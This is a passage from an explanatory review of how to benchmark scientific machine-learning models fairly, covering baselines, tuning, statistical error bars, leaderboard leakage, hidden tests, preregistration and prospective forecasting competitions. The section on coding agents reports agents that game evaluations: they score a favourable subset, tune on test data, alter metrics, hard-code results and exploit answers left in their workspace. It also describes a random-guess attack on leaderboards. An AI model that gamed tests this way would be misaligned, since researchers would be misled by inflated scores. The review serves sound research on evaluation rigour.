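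Correcting an ensemble's bias can improve its score substantially. Suppose the possible temperatures have a standard deviation of 2 °C and an ensemble has the right spread but is 1.4 °C too warm. Its expected continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is 1.40 °C. Subtracting the bias lowers this to 1.13 °C, an improvement of 19% without any new information about the weather. A learned model that improved on the raw ensemble by 10% would still score worse than the corrected ensemble.

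A benchmark should therefore report the physical model's forecast both raw and post-processed to correct its biases. The builders have to fit the correction on years before the test period and offer the same correction to the learned models, which can also be biased. Starting the physical model from ERA5 and scoring it against ERA5 gives it the same starting data and reference as the learned models but does not remove its biases, so the post-processed forecast is still needed.

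ECMWF's regular upgrades can change the errors that post-processing has learned to correct. Correcting each place and variable separately can also break the links between them, so that the corrected forecast no longer describes one consistent storm. *WeatherBench 2* gives these links as a reason to design probabilistic models from the start instead of adding probabilities afterwards. A good post-processed baseline is therefore most informative for local temperature or wind, and less so for the path of a cyclone.

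### Equal tuning and full costs

Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good designs look better. Suppose a method's performance varies roughly normally across settings, with a standard deviation of $s$. The best of 50 settings will be about 2.25$s$ above average, and the best of five about 1.16$s$. A new model tuned 50 times therefore gains about 1.1$s$ over an equally good baseline tuned five times, and more over one left on its default settings.

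A fair comparison gives each method the same tuning budget, in trials or hours, and the same validation data. Wyder and colleagues did this in their benchmark of 12 small tasks, with a limit of eight hours per task. A linear regression may need only a few minutes and doesn't have to use the rest. For an established scientific code, tuning means choosing the algorithm, grid and stopping point, ideally with a specialist's help.

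The main measure of speed should be the time each method takes to reach a stated accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim suggest plotting run time against accuracy, so that readers can choose their own trade-off. They also recommend explaining the choice of hardware and being wary of comparing a specialised network with a general-purpose package, which is slower because it is built to handle many kinds of problem. Yang and Wang add that a report should state what each timing includes, because loading a model or setting up a solver can take up a substantial share of a short run.

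A learned model also has costs before its first use. If $C_{\text{data}}$ and $C_{\text{train}}$ are the times needed to generate the training data and train the model, $t_B$ is the baseline's time per use at equal accuracy, and $s$ is now the speed-up, the model saves time only after

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{train}}}{t_B\,(1 - 1/s)}$$

uses. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, apply this to the main example in the original paper on the Fourier neural operator. The network took 0.005 seconds and the standard solver 2.2 seconds, a speed-up of 440. But generating data and training took about 12 hours, so break-even came at roughly 20,000 uses. The application needed 30,000, which took 12 hours in total instead of 18, an overall speed-up of 1.5. If a better solver reduced the speed-up per use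 from 440 to 7, and nothing else changed, break-even would rise to about 1.4 million uses.

Huang and colleagues also measured break-even for flow through a porous material. With 1,000 training solutions and an error below 1%, the network needed about 31,000 uses to break even on a 64-by-64 grid and 920,000 on a 512-by-512 grid. The finer grid made the network slower but hardly more accurate, while the standard solver could match the network's accuracy on a coarse grid. Training made up about 97% of the initial computation, so training with 20 settings instead of one would raise the number of uses needed almost twentyfold, unless it also improved the model.

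Weather is a more favourable case. ERA5 already exists, so a developer doesn't have to produce the training data. According to *WeatherBench 2*, GraphCast makes a forecast in about a minute on one specialised chip, while ECMWF's physical model needs about 50 minutes on 64 computers with 128 processor cores each. A centre that issues forecasts several times a day, with dozens of ensemble members, can soon save more computing time than the training used.

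### Publishing a method that does not yet win

McGreivy and Hakim say that journals should not reject a paper because its method performs worse than the baseline, though they may reject it for making the comparison badly. This policy would remove a strong incentive to choose a weak baseline. Publishing a well-measured negative result also saves other groups from repeating the attempt.

Machine learning for weather forecasting would have had much less to build on if journals and conferences had accepted only models that beat physical forecasts. The models trained on the first WeatherBench in 2020 and 2021 did not come close to doing so. In 2022, Keisler's graph network matched some operational models on several measures. GraphCast then built on Keisler's work and beat ECMWF's high-resolution forecast on many measures.

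Weather forecasting is an example chosen because it succeeded, however, and many methods that lose to baselines today will keep losing. A paper on a losing method should give evidence that the method could improve, such as an error that is still falling as the training data grow, or identify a use for which the method already has an advantage. The abstract should report how the method compares with the strongest baseline.

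## Chance, repeated testing and hidden test sets

A model can beat a strong baseline on a well-chosen metric by luck. Training uses random numbers, so the same design produces a somewhat different model each time. The test set holds a limited number of independent cases, which may happen to suit one model. Researchers who try many versions and report the best also tend to pick one whose test score was raised by luck.

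### Random differences between training runs

A neural network starts with random internal numbers and usually receives its training examples in random order. A number called the seed controls both. Kutz and colleagues trained one network 1,000 times to fit a noisy curve between x = 20 and x = 40, then tested it between 0 and 50. The fit to the training data hardly varied, but the RMSE over the test range ran from about 29 to 185, with an average of 67. A researcher who reported only the best run would therefore show less than half the average error without having improved the method. Most of the test range lay outside the training range, where the data constrain a network little, so the spread is probably larger than in ordinary forecasting. But some scores in the benchmark of twelve small tasks also varied by 40 points or more between runs.

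Averaging several runs reduces this noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the mean of $m$ runs has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{m}$. To detect a true gap $g$ between two methods 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

$$m \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{g^2}$$

runs of each method. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) use this rule in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. A gap of half a standard deviation needs 64 runs of each method, and five runs of each can reliably detect only gaps of about 1.8 standard deviations.

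Most groups can't retrain a large weather model even five times, so their published scores contain an unknown amount of seed variation. They could estimate it roughly by retraining a smaller version several times. Extra runs can't remove the effect of an unlucky choice of test cases, because every run is scored on the same ones.

### How many independent cases a test year contains

The main test in *WeatherBench 2* uses 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020. Suppose a researcher compares two models by averaging each model's error over the globe for every forecast and subtracting one average from the other. If the 732 differences were independent, the standard error of their mean would be their standard deviation divided by √732.

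Weather patterns last for days, however, so a pattern that suits one model at midnight usually still suits it at noon. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of $r$, and differences $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $r^k$, then $n$ of them carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. With $r$ = 0.8, chosen here for illustration, 732 forecasts carry the information of about 81. The correct error bar is √(732/81) ≈ 3 times as wide as the naive one.

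If error bars are three times too narrow, a researcher comparing two equally good models will find a "significant" difference about half the time, instead of 5% of the time. Suppose model A's error is 0.03 °C lower on average than model B's, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. The naive standard error is 0.011 °C, so model A's lead is 2.7 standard errors and looks convincing. The corrected standard error is 0.033 °C, which reduces the lead to 0.9 standard errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

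### Paired differences and block bootstrapping

The researcher in this example worked with differences because both models tend to find the same days hard. If the two models' errors have standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the difference is

$$s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B$$

With $s_A = s_B = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.45. A researcher who treated the two sets of errors as unrelated would calculate 1.41 instead, and would need ten times as many cases to detect the same gap.

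But pairing can't separate nearly equal models. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) ran paired tests on the leading entries in a Kaggle competition, using 8,400 test cases that had not been used to choose those entries. After they corrected for the nine comparisons, the top entry differed significantly from only two of the next nine.

A block bootstrap estimates the error bar without assuming that correlations follow a simple formula:

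1. Cut the year's differences into blocks of consecutive forecasts, for example ten days each.
2. Draw blocks at random, allowing repeats, until they fill a year.
3. Average the differences in this artificial year.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

Drawing whole blocks preserves the correlation between neighbouring forecasts except where blocks meet, so short blocks make the error bar too narrow. With $r$ = 0.8, the error bar is about 12% too narrow with ten-day blocks and about 4% too narrow with 30-day blocks. But a year contains only twelve 30-day blocks, which makes the estimate of the error bar unreliable.

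Resampling 2020 cannot show how the models would have done in a year with different ocean temperatures or more hurricanes. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, writing that evaluations so far have covered "one or a few years at best" and that the timescales of atmospheric processes call for caution about the conclusions. The same caution applies to physical models. Bröcker and colleagues expect bootstrapping or cross-validation over several years to be very important for some time. They also warn that anyone selling forecasts has an incentive to choose variables and periods that make the product look good, even when the metric is objective.

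A centre can run a physical model on any past year, but it would have to retrain a learned model for each one. It takes less computing to report results for the few years available and treat a small lead as inconclusive.

### The best of many tries

If 100 groups enter equally good models, the test scores will still differ by chance, and one model will rank first. The table shows how much the winner's score overstates its true quality on average, assuming the scores have independent, normally distributed errors.

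| Equally good models tried | Apparent advantage of the best, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 |

With the corrected standard error of 0.033 °C from the weather example, the best-scoring of 100 equally good models would appear 0.08 °C better than it is. This apparent improvement would usually pass an ordinary significance test, which has a threshold of about two standard errors. The same arithmetic applies when one group tries 100 settings and scores each on the test set.

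Real models tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, which reduces the effect. If the errors in any two models' scores have correlation $\rho$, the effect is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho$ = 0.9, the best of 100 models scores only 0.8 standard errors too high.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks to measure how much tuning on the test set inflates scores. In each run they divided the data at random, trained one design with 30 settings, and compared the setting that did best on the validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the test score on every benchmark, but usually by less than the variation from other sources of chance, such as how the data were divided. When they tuned every design on the test set, the ranking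 of designs barely changed.

The ranking is much less reliable when only some entrants tune on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Koleiev and colleagues of leaderboards for drug properties such as absorption and toxicity. In that study, one model deliberately tuned on the test set reached the top ranks.

The published procedures of some scientific benchmarks include selecting models on the test set. In CarbonGlobe, a benchmark for forecasting the carbon stored in forests, the original developers used the test set to choose which saved version of a model to keep. *Automating ML for Science* instead moved a tenth of the training data into a validation set and used that to choose, and the baseline's error rose from 0.571 to 0.604. Part of this 6% increase comes from having less training data.

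### The Ladder mechanism

Entrants on a public leaderboard see each score before designing their next entry. This is called adaptive reuse, and it can leak the hidden answers even though nobody publishes them.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that raises a leaderboard score without any knowledge of the task. The attacker submits many lists of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each case. Each kept list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 submissions against 4,000 hidden answers produce a final entry that is right on 61% of the leaderboard cases but only 50% of new cases.

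The Ladder mechanism limits such leaks by publishing a new score only after a clear improvement. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$ and treats each submission as follows:

1. Compute its error on the hidden data.
2. If the error is lower than the best published error by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, show the old best error again.

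With a step size of 0.01, a series of submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Error on the hidden data | Error needed for a new score | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.304 | Any | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.296 | Below 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.287 | Below 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.281 | Below 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.272 | Below 0.28 | 0.27 |

An error between 0 and 1 can fall by a full step only about $1/\eta$ times, so entrants can learn little about the answers from the published scores, no matter how many entries they submit. The drawback is that small real improvements, such as the second and fourth submissions, get no credit.

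Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the published best score and the true quality of the best model so far. For $k$ submissions and $n$ independent test cases, and leaving out constant factors, they prove that

$$\text{Ladder: at most } \left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3} \qquad \text{unrestricted leaderboard under attack: at least } \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

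With 4,000 test cases, increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the unrestricted leaderboard's bound by 10 but the Ladder's by only 1.1. However, halving the Ladder's bound takes roughly eight times as many test cases.

Organisers may not know what step size to choose, so a second version of the Ladder sets it automatically by requiring an improvement of at least one standard error of the paired difference. On weather data, that standard error would have to allow for the correlation between forecasts. Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 real submissions from the Kaggle competition, and the order of the top ten hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows only that the Ladder does no harm in an ordinary competition. The evidence that it protects against abuse comes from the simulated attack.

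Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, restricted the feedback further. They had AI research agents develop models for eight datasets and told the agents only whether each attempt beat the previous best. The agents did at least as well as when they saw full scores, so hiding small differences seems to do honest entrants little harm.

Two common features of scientific competitions weaken the protection: entrants with multiple accounts, and the publication of several metrics, which most scientific benchmarks do. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) considers leaderboards that must track the best entry under every possible weighting of the metrics, and proves that, over a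 certain range, the penalty for adaptive reuse grows exponentially with the number of metrics.

### Why rankings survived on ImageNet

ImageNet's ranking of models held up after years of open reuse, even though leaderboards can easily leak information about their test sets. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set and found that models scored lower but kept their order. They found the same for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. The lower scores therefore probably mean that the new images were slightly harder. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI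 Evaluation* (2025) cites a similar finding for Kaggle, where public leaderboards were a very good guide to the order of entries on private test data.

In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, Hardt describes an even harder test called ImageNot. Researchers built a dataset the size of ImageNet from noisy web images, chosen to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. They then trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

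One explanation is that researchers may in effect apply the Ladder themselves, by reacting only to clear improvements over the previous best. Another, from Bertran and colleagues, is that successful methods can be described in a few words and so can't contain much information about particular test cases. They had one agent develop a model, reduced its strategy to a prompt of at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text), and gave this to a fresh agent with no access to the validation data. The fresh agent largely matched the original performance. For one language model, 16 tokens were enough, but 8 were not.

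Hardt does not expect the stability to extend to language models, because their training data are unknown and a worse model can outscore a better one if its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task data before testing it. A scientific benchmark with fixed training data already does something similar.

### Whether small scientific test sets are as robust

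ImageNet models are usually tested on 50,000 images, and their accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points during the 2010s. Scientific test sets are often much smaller. The table shows how much chance alone can change the measured accuracy of a model whose true accuracy is 75%.

| Independent test cases | Standard error, in percentage points | Apparent advantage of the best of 100 equal models |
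|---|---|---|
| 50,000, as in ImageNet | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 285, as in the CASF-2016 binding test | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 81, as in the weather example | 4.8 | 12 |

CASF-2016 and weather benchmarks use other metrics, but their error bars widen with fewer cases in the same way. Correlation between models would make every value in the last column smaller.

Theoretical guarantees also weaken as test sets shrink. Bertran and colleagues guarantee that, with 5,000 test cases, 50 submissions and up to seven improvements, each new best score is within 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points of its true value. With 81 cases, the same formula gives 19 to 37 points, which is too wide to distinguish between serious competitors.

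In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) searched for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. It could check its ideas against only six AI models. Over 34 attempts, the average error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, withheld from the search, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

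The ImageNet result probably also holds for scientific models whose scores are far apart, such as GraphCast and the weakest early weather networks. It gives little reason to trust the ranking of models whose scores differ by one or two standard errors.

### How hidden test sets work

A hidden test set addresses selection by withholding the answers from entrants. Kutz and colleagues propose using an outside organisation, Sage Bionetworks, as referee and requiring entrants to publish code that reproduces their results.

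Kaggle usually releases the test inputs but withholds the answers. It splits the test cases into a public part, used for scores during the competition, and a private part, used for the final ranking. It also limits how often entrants may submit. Rounding the scores adds little protection unless it is coarse. According to Blum and Hardt, Kaggle rounded to the fifth decimal place, but with 4,000 test cases the attack works unless the rounding is coarser than about 0.016.

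The private part of the test set gives a clean final score only if the organisers use it once. If they reuse it for the next year's competition, entrants can choose their methods using the previous results, and it becomes another validation set.

Hidden answers can still escape, or become unnecessary, in several ways:

| Route | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated scores | A majority vote of random guesses | Few submissions, or the Ladder |
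| Several accounts | One team collects many sets of scores | One Ladder for each rank instead of each team |
| Test inputs | A model uses averages over all the test cases it receives | Supply the cases one at a time |
| Shared files | A coding agent finds the answers on its computer | Score entries on a separate machine |
| Public archives | ERA5 already contains the weather of any past test year | Test on dates still in the future |

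Keeping part of a test set private makes scores less precise, because each score is based on fewer cases. The competition that Blum and Hardt studied divided its 12,000 test cases into 3,600 public and 8,400 private ones, which made the standard error of a public score 1.8 times as large as it would have been with all 12,000. If a benchmark has only 285 cases, neither part may be large enough to give a precise score.

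Hidden testing also creates a lot of work for organisers. To prepare 20 published scientific benchmarks for it, *Automating ML for Science* first had to reproduce each baseline. For three benchmarks, it had to add a training program missing from the official release. Two reviewers then checked every set-up.

Researchers may also avoid a hidden test because it is inconvenient. Fregonara and colleagues point out that the organisers of GLUE, a set of language tasks, withhold the test answers, so many researchers report results on the public development set instead. Some also used that set to choose their models.

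### Coding agents and public leaderboards

Coding agents can run dozens of experiments overnight, which makes repeated testing much easier. *Automating ML for Science* has the most direct measurements for scientific benchmarks. In a pilot study, an agent received the paper, code and data for 12 tasks as their developers had released them, and tried to improve the reported score. It gamed the evaluation on five of the 12, using methods that included scoring only a favourable part of the test set, choosing settings with test data, changing the metric and writing final results directly into the code.

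For the main study, the researchers removed the test data from the agents' computers. Four agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each had 12 hours and eight processors to improve the best published model on each of the 20 benchmarks. A separate agent scored the results, and another searched the records for cheating and flagged no runs. This is fairly good evidence that the agents didn't cheat, because auditors built on three different models had caught all five known cases from the pilot, though they could miss subtler methods. The researchers had also repaired the code and defined the metrics clearly, so hiding the test set may not be the only reason no runs were flagged.

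On every benchmark, at least one agent improved on the reproduced baseline. The average gain ranged from 4.4% for the GPT-5.4 agent to 10.4% for Claude Opus. But this result takes the best of four test scores, so some of the smallest gains could be luck. On a benchmark for classifying astronomical events, the best gain was 1.5%, and four runs of the Opus agent gave gains between −0.3% and 0.9%. Luck can't explain the largest gains. On a power-grid benchmark, four Opus runs reduced the error by 65%, 64%, 33% and 29%. In the two best runs, the agent had found a better way to state the training objective.

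Agents given access to the answers often use them. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) left the public evaluation answers in the workspace on 34 tasks adapted from Kaggle and repeatedly asked agents for a higher score. The agents exploited the answers in 403 of 1,326 runs. The instructions matter too. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, 38 of 102 successive best models scored over 10% better on the validation data than on new data.

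Entries that break a benchmark's data rules can still score well on a hidden test set. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts late flights, using 2005 data for training, 2006 data for evaluation and a million other flights from 2006 as a hidden test. In their main experiment, ten of 312 runs broke the data rules, for example by training on the evaluation flights, and those ten included the seven with the highest hidden test scores. The agents had not seen the hidden answers, but training on the evaluation flights gave them more 2006 data than the rules allowed. Organisers therefore have to check the code before they rank the entries.

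The experiment also shows how unreliable a single run is. Six combinations of agent and language model each made 52 attempts. Their average scores spanned a range of 0.0095 AUROC, which was smaller than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between repeated runs of one combination. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka averaged three runs each of two combinations with the same language model, the weaker combination scored higher 28 to 44% of the time. Making three attempts and keeping the one with the best evaluation score, after rejecting any that broke the rules, still raised the typical hidden score by 0.0081.

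Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then retrained the programs from this and a follow-up experiment and tested them on flights from 2007. The 446 programs that followed the rules had beaten the starting code by an average of 0.028 on the hidden flights from 2006, but their average gain fell to 0.009 on the 2007 flights, where 33 did worse than the starting code. The hidden flights came from the same year as the evaluation flights, so testing on them could not show that most of the gain was specific to 2006.

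## Protocols registered before the outcome is known

Testing a model on future events prevents the outcomes from leaking into it. Leakage is possible with past test years because their weather is already public in ERA5. However, testing on future events means researchers have to wait for the results, and the score can still be lucky or badly chosen.

Researchers can commit themselves before a test in several ways. They can register a plan by publishing a dated statement of the data, metric and analysis. They can freeze a model, meaning they stop changing its design and fitted parameters. Or they can submit their predictions to a third party before the event.

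| Commitment | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a plan | Quietly changing the target, metric or baseline after seeing results | The researcher has already seen the test data and writes a plan to suit them |
| Freezing a model | Adjusting the model in response to its test scores | The test data were in the training set, or the researcher picks a flattering metric afterwards |
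| Lodging predictions | Any use of the outcome by the model or its builders | The team lodges many predictions and publicises the best |

Registering both the forecasts and an evaluation plan works better than registering either alone. A team that registers forecasts from 20 equally good models and later publishes only the best score will probably overstate its skill, even though no forecast used the outcome. A registered plan that names one model as the main entry would prevent this.

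Earthquake researchers call a test pseudo-prospective if the modellers fit a model to data up to some date and then forecast a later period that is also in the past (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting*). EarthquakeNPP works this way, as does any weather benchmark with a fixed past test year. Modellers can fit only to data from before the cutoff and still be influenced by what they remember of the later period. Someone who knows that the test years contain a large aftershock sequence may design a model that handles such sequences well.

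Zhang and colleagues also describe a delayed prospective test, in which the model stays isolated from later data and runs after the event. This can be as strict as registering predictions in advance if an outsider holds both the frozen model and its input data as they stood before the event. Agencies revise earthquake catalogues and weather analyses, so input data downloaded later may include corrections that no forecaster had.

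### A registration form for predictive models

Registering a plan takes the least effort of these commitments, and researchers in psychology and medicine already do it widely. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, adapt it to machine learning. They show why it is needed with the example of predicting how widely a social media post will spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many. With the same data, a model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both during training could publish the first as a success and drop the second, without misusing the test set.

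The researcher fills in the registration form in two stages. Before any training, they state the question, the outcome to predict, the inputs, the split, any filtering, the metrics and the baselines. They may look at the range of a variable beforehand, but not at how the inputs relate to the outcome. After validation and before the test, they record the final method, its settings and random seeds, any earlier access to the test data, and any departures from the first stage. They may change the plan as long as readers can see the change.

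Hofman and colleagues then watched six PhD students use the form for 90 minutes each while working on a task to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students needed reminders to commit to a choice. One had registered a plan to fill gaps in the data with the mean, later decided that the most common value would be better, and kept to the mean anyway. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three students said they would respect the plan, and the other three described steps that would reuse the test data. Five of the six saw clear value in the procedure. The study had few participants and no comparison group, so it is evidence that the form is usable and easily misunderstood, but not that it makes published scores more accurate.

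A thesis by Lange proposes a template for studies that compare statistical methods and applies it to a large benchmark experiment. The results more or less confirmed an earlier simulation study, which had found that random forests need more data per input variable than logistic regression to reach their best performance. This is only one application, and measuring whether registration reduces inflated results would require comparing many registered and unregistered studies.

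An established benchmark already fixes most of the details required in the first stage of the form, so entrants would gain more from the second stage, especially the question about earlier access to the test data. Hofman and colleagues expect registration to help most where new data are hard to get. Where new data arrive daily, they think users will eventually notice an overfitted model anyway.

### Earthquake forecasts for California

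Seismologists began submitting forecasts for an organised comparison long before machine learning researchers did. The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) working group formed in 2001 and invited competing forecasts for California. Entrants could use only data from before 2006, and their forecasts covered the five years from January 2006. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (Bray and Schoenberg, 2013) describes the rules and the problems that followed.

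Each forecast gave an expected number of earthquakes for every bin, a bin being one small area and one narrow range of magnitudes over the test period. The organisers treated the counts as independent and Poisson-distributed, which is the standard assumption for rare, unrelated events. If a model expects $\lambda_i$ earthquakes in bin $i$ and $n_i$ occur, the logarithm of the model's likelihood is

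$$\log L = \sum_i \left(n_i \log \lambda_i - \lambda_i - \log n_i!\right)$$

The tests compare the likelihood of the real earthquake record under the model, or part of that likelihood, with the values for many records simulated from the model. The researchers reject the model if the real record's value is unusually low.

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| N-test | The total number of earthquakes |
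| S-test | Their locations |
| M-test | Their magnitudes |
| L-test | Number, location and magnitude together |
| R-test | Whether the gap in likelihood between two models is what the first would predict |

These tests can reject the better of two models. Suppose a region has 10,000 cells. Model A puts 90% of the probability in a fault zone of 100 cells and spreads the rest evenly. Model B gives every cell the same probability. Ten earthquakes then strike ten different cells, five in the fault zone and five outside it. These locations are about 62,000 times more probable under A than under B. But under A, five or more of ten earthquakes would fall outside the zone only 0.16% of the time, so the S-test rejects A, while B passes because it favors no location.

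Bray and Schoenberg report that such contradictions were common in practice. In one comparison of five RELM models, the model with the highest likelihood came closest to rejection on the L-test. They write that such results caused much confusion at a meeting of the Seismological Society of America. It is safer to choose between models by comparing their likelihoods directly, and to use the consistency tests only to find out what is wrong with each model.

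The main difficulty was the small number of independent earthquakes. In the five years, 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more struck the test region, but 17 of them belonged to the sequence of the April 2010 El Mayor-Cucapah earthquake, which leaves at most 15 independent cases. The sequence also violates the assumption that earthquake counts follow a Poisson distribution. Under that assumption, a forecast of 15 earthquakes has a standard deviation of about 4, so one sequence of 17 can make a model fail the N-test even if it forecasts the locations well.

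As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become ten times less frequent with each extra unit of magnitude. If the region has 31 above magnitude 4.95 in five years, it should have about three above 5.95 in the same period, and one above 6.95 about every 16 years. A test of forecasts for the most damaging earthquakes could therefore take several decades.

No model clearly won. Bray and Schoenberg compare two of the models by issuing an alarm wherever the forecast rate exceeds a threshold and counting the earthquakes missed. A model by Shen, Jackson and Kagan did slightly better at high thresholds, while one by Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson, which smooths the locations of past earthquakes, did noticeably better at lower thresholds. In other prospective tests, methods that issue alarms for a specific region and period, including one called Reverse Tracing of Precursors, have generally failed to outperform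 smoothing. Such negative results may be the most useful product of prospective testing in seismology, because a method with many adjustable choices can easily look successful on past earthquakes.

RELM grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which supplies standard data, keeps an inventory of models and publishes the rules for testing them. Its experiments cover many parts of the world, so each year of testing includes more earthquakes. Some seismologists argue that this kind of test is inappropriate for certain models, such as the one California consults for building codes and insurance rates. Bray and Schoenberg reject this argument as contrary to basic scientific principles. A short test provides little evidence about the rare earthquakes that building codes are designed for, but it can still check the same model's predictions for moderate ones.

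### Blind tests with answers that already exist

A blind test requires only that entrants do not have the answers. CASP, the protein structure challenge, runs one every two years. Laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures they have solved but not published, or are about to solve. Entrants submit predicted structures by a deadline, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental ones. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on the main measure of accuracy. Nobody could attribute this to tuning on the test proteins, which is a large part of why biologists accepted the result so quickly. The 2024 round also covered protein complexes, RNA and drug-like ligands.

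Drug discovery researchers have adopted the same procedure. In 2025, the antiviral project ASAP Discovery ran a challenge with Polaris and OpenADMET, using its own unreleased measurements. Entrants predicted how strongly molecules inhibit an enzyme that the viruses behind COVID-19 and MERS need to multiply. They also predicted how the molecules sit in the enzyme and several properties that determine whether a molecule could work as a drug.

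Blind tests give results sooner than forecasts of the future, because the organisers can score entries as soon as the deadline passes. But they depend on the answers staying secret, and a laboratory may publish early. A close relative of the target may also already be in the public archive, as Runs N' Poses found for most structures released after the models' training cutoff. The organisers can test only the results that laboratories are willing to hold back.

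### The rules of the AI Weather Quest

A weather forecasting centre can collect predictions every week before the outcomes are known. ECMWF has done this since August 2025 in the AI Weather Quest, a competition endorsed by the World Meteorological Organization. Entrants forecast three to four weeks ahead. By then, the starting state of the atmosphere has lost most of its influence, and slower influences, such as ocean temperatures, are weak. Many forecasts at this range are worse than climatology.

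Each team may enter up to three models. For each cell of a 1.5-degree grid, a model gives probabilities for five categories each of average temperature, average pressure and total rainfall over days 19 to 25 and over days 26 to 32. The categories are quintiles, each containing a fifth of past values for that place and time of year. ECMWF calculates the boundaries from 100 past weeks, using five dates around the target date in each of 20 years. Scoring covers pressure everywhere, temperature only over land, and rainfall only over land that is not persistently dry.

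Entrants have four days to submit, and ECMWF publishes the scores on day 37, according to its *Whats Next presentation* (2026). A season has 13 weekly forecasts, so the last scores arrive about four months after the first forecast starts.

ECMWF's *Evaluation System* sets out the ranked probability skill score (RPSS), which uses cumulative probabilities. Let $Y_k$ be the forecast probability that the value falls in category $k$ or lower, and let $P_k$ be the same for climatology, which is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. $O_k$ is 1 if the observed value did fall in category $k$ or lower, and 0 otherwise. Then

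$$\text{RPSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5}(Y_k - O_k)^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{5}(P_k - O_k)^2}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, and giving every category 20% scores 0. Because the probabilities are cumulative, a near miss costs less than a distant one. Take a forecast that gives 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30% to the categories from coldest to warmest:

| Observed category | Forecast's penalty | Climatology's penalty | RPSS |
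|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest | 1.90 | 1.20 | −0.58 |
| Second | 1.10 | 0.60 | −0.83 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| Fourth | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Warmest | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.42 |

If these probabilities are exactly right, the forecast's average penalty is 0.70 and climatology's is 0.80, so the long-run RPSS is only 0.125. Yet the forecaster knows that the two warm categories are three times as likely as the two cold ones, which is a lot to know a month ahead. Forecasts that score below 0.1 in the Quest can therefore still be useful.

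To score a whole season, ECMWF adds up the penalties over all weeks and places, weighted by area, and then takes the ratio. Averaging the weekly scores instead would give too much weight to weeks in which climatology happened to do well. If the outcome falls in the warmest category one week and the second category the next, the forecast above has an average weekly score of −0.21. But its penalties total 1.80, the same as climatology's, so its season score is 0. The effect is smaller in the real competition, because each weekly score already covers the whole globe.

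To appear in ECMWF's season ranking, a team must submit forecasts from the same model in all 13 weeks. This stops teams from skipping weeks that look difficult or switching to whichever of their models is doing best. Some selection remains, because ECMWF ranks each team by its best model.

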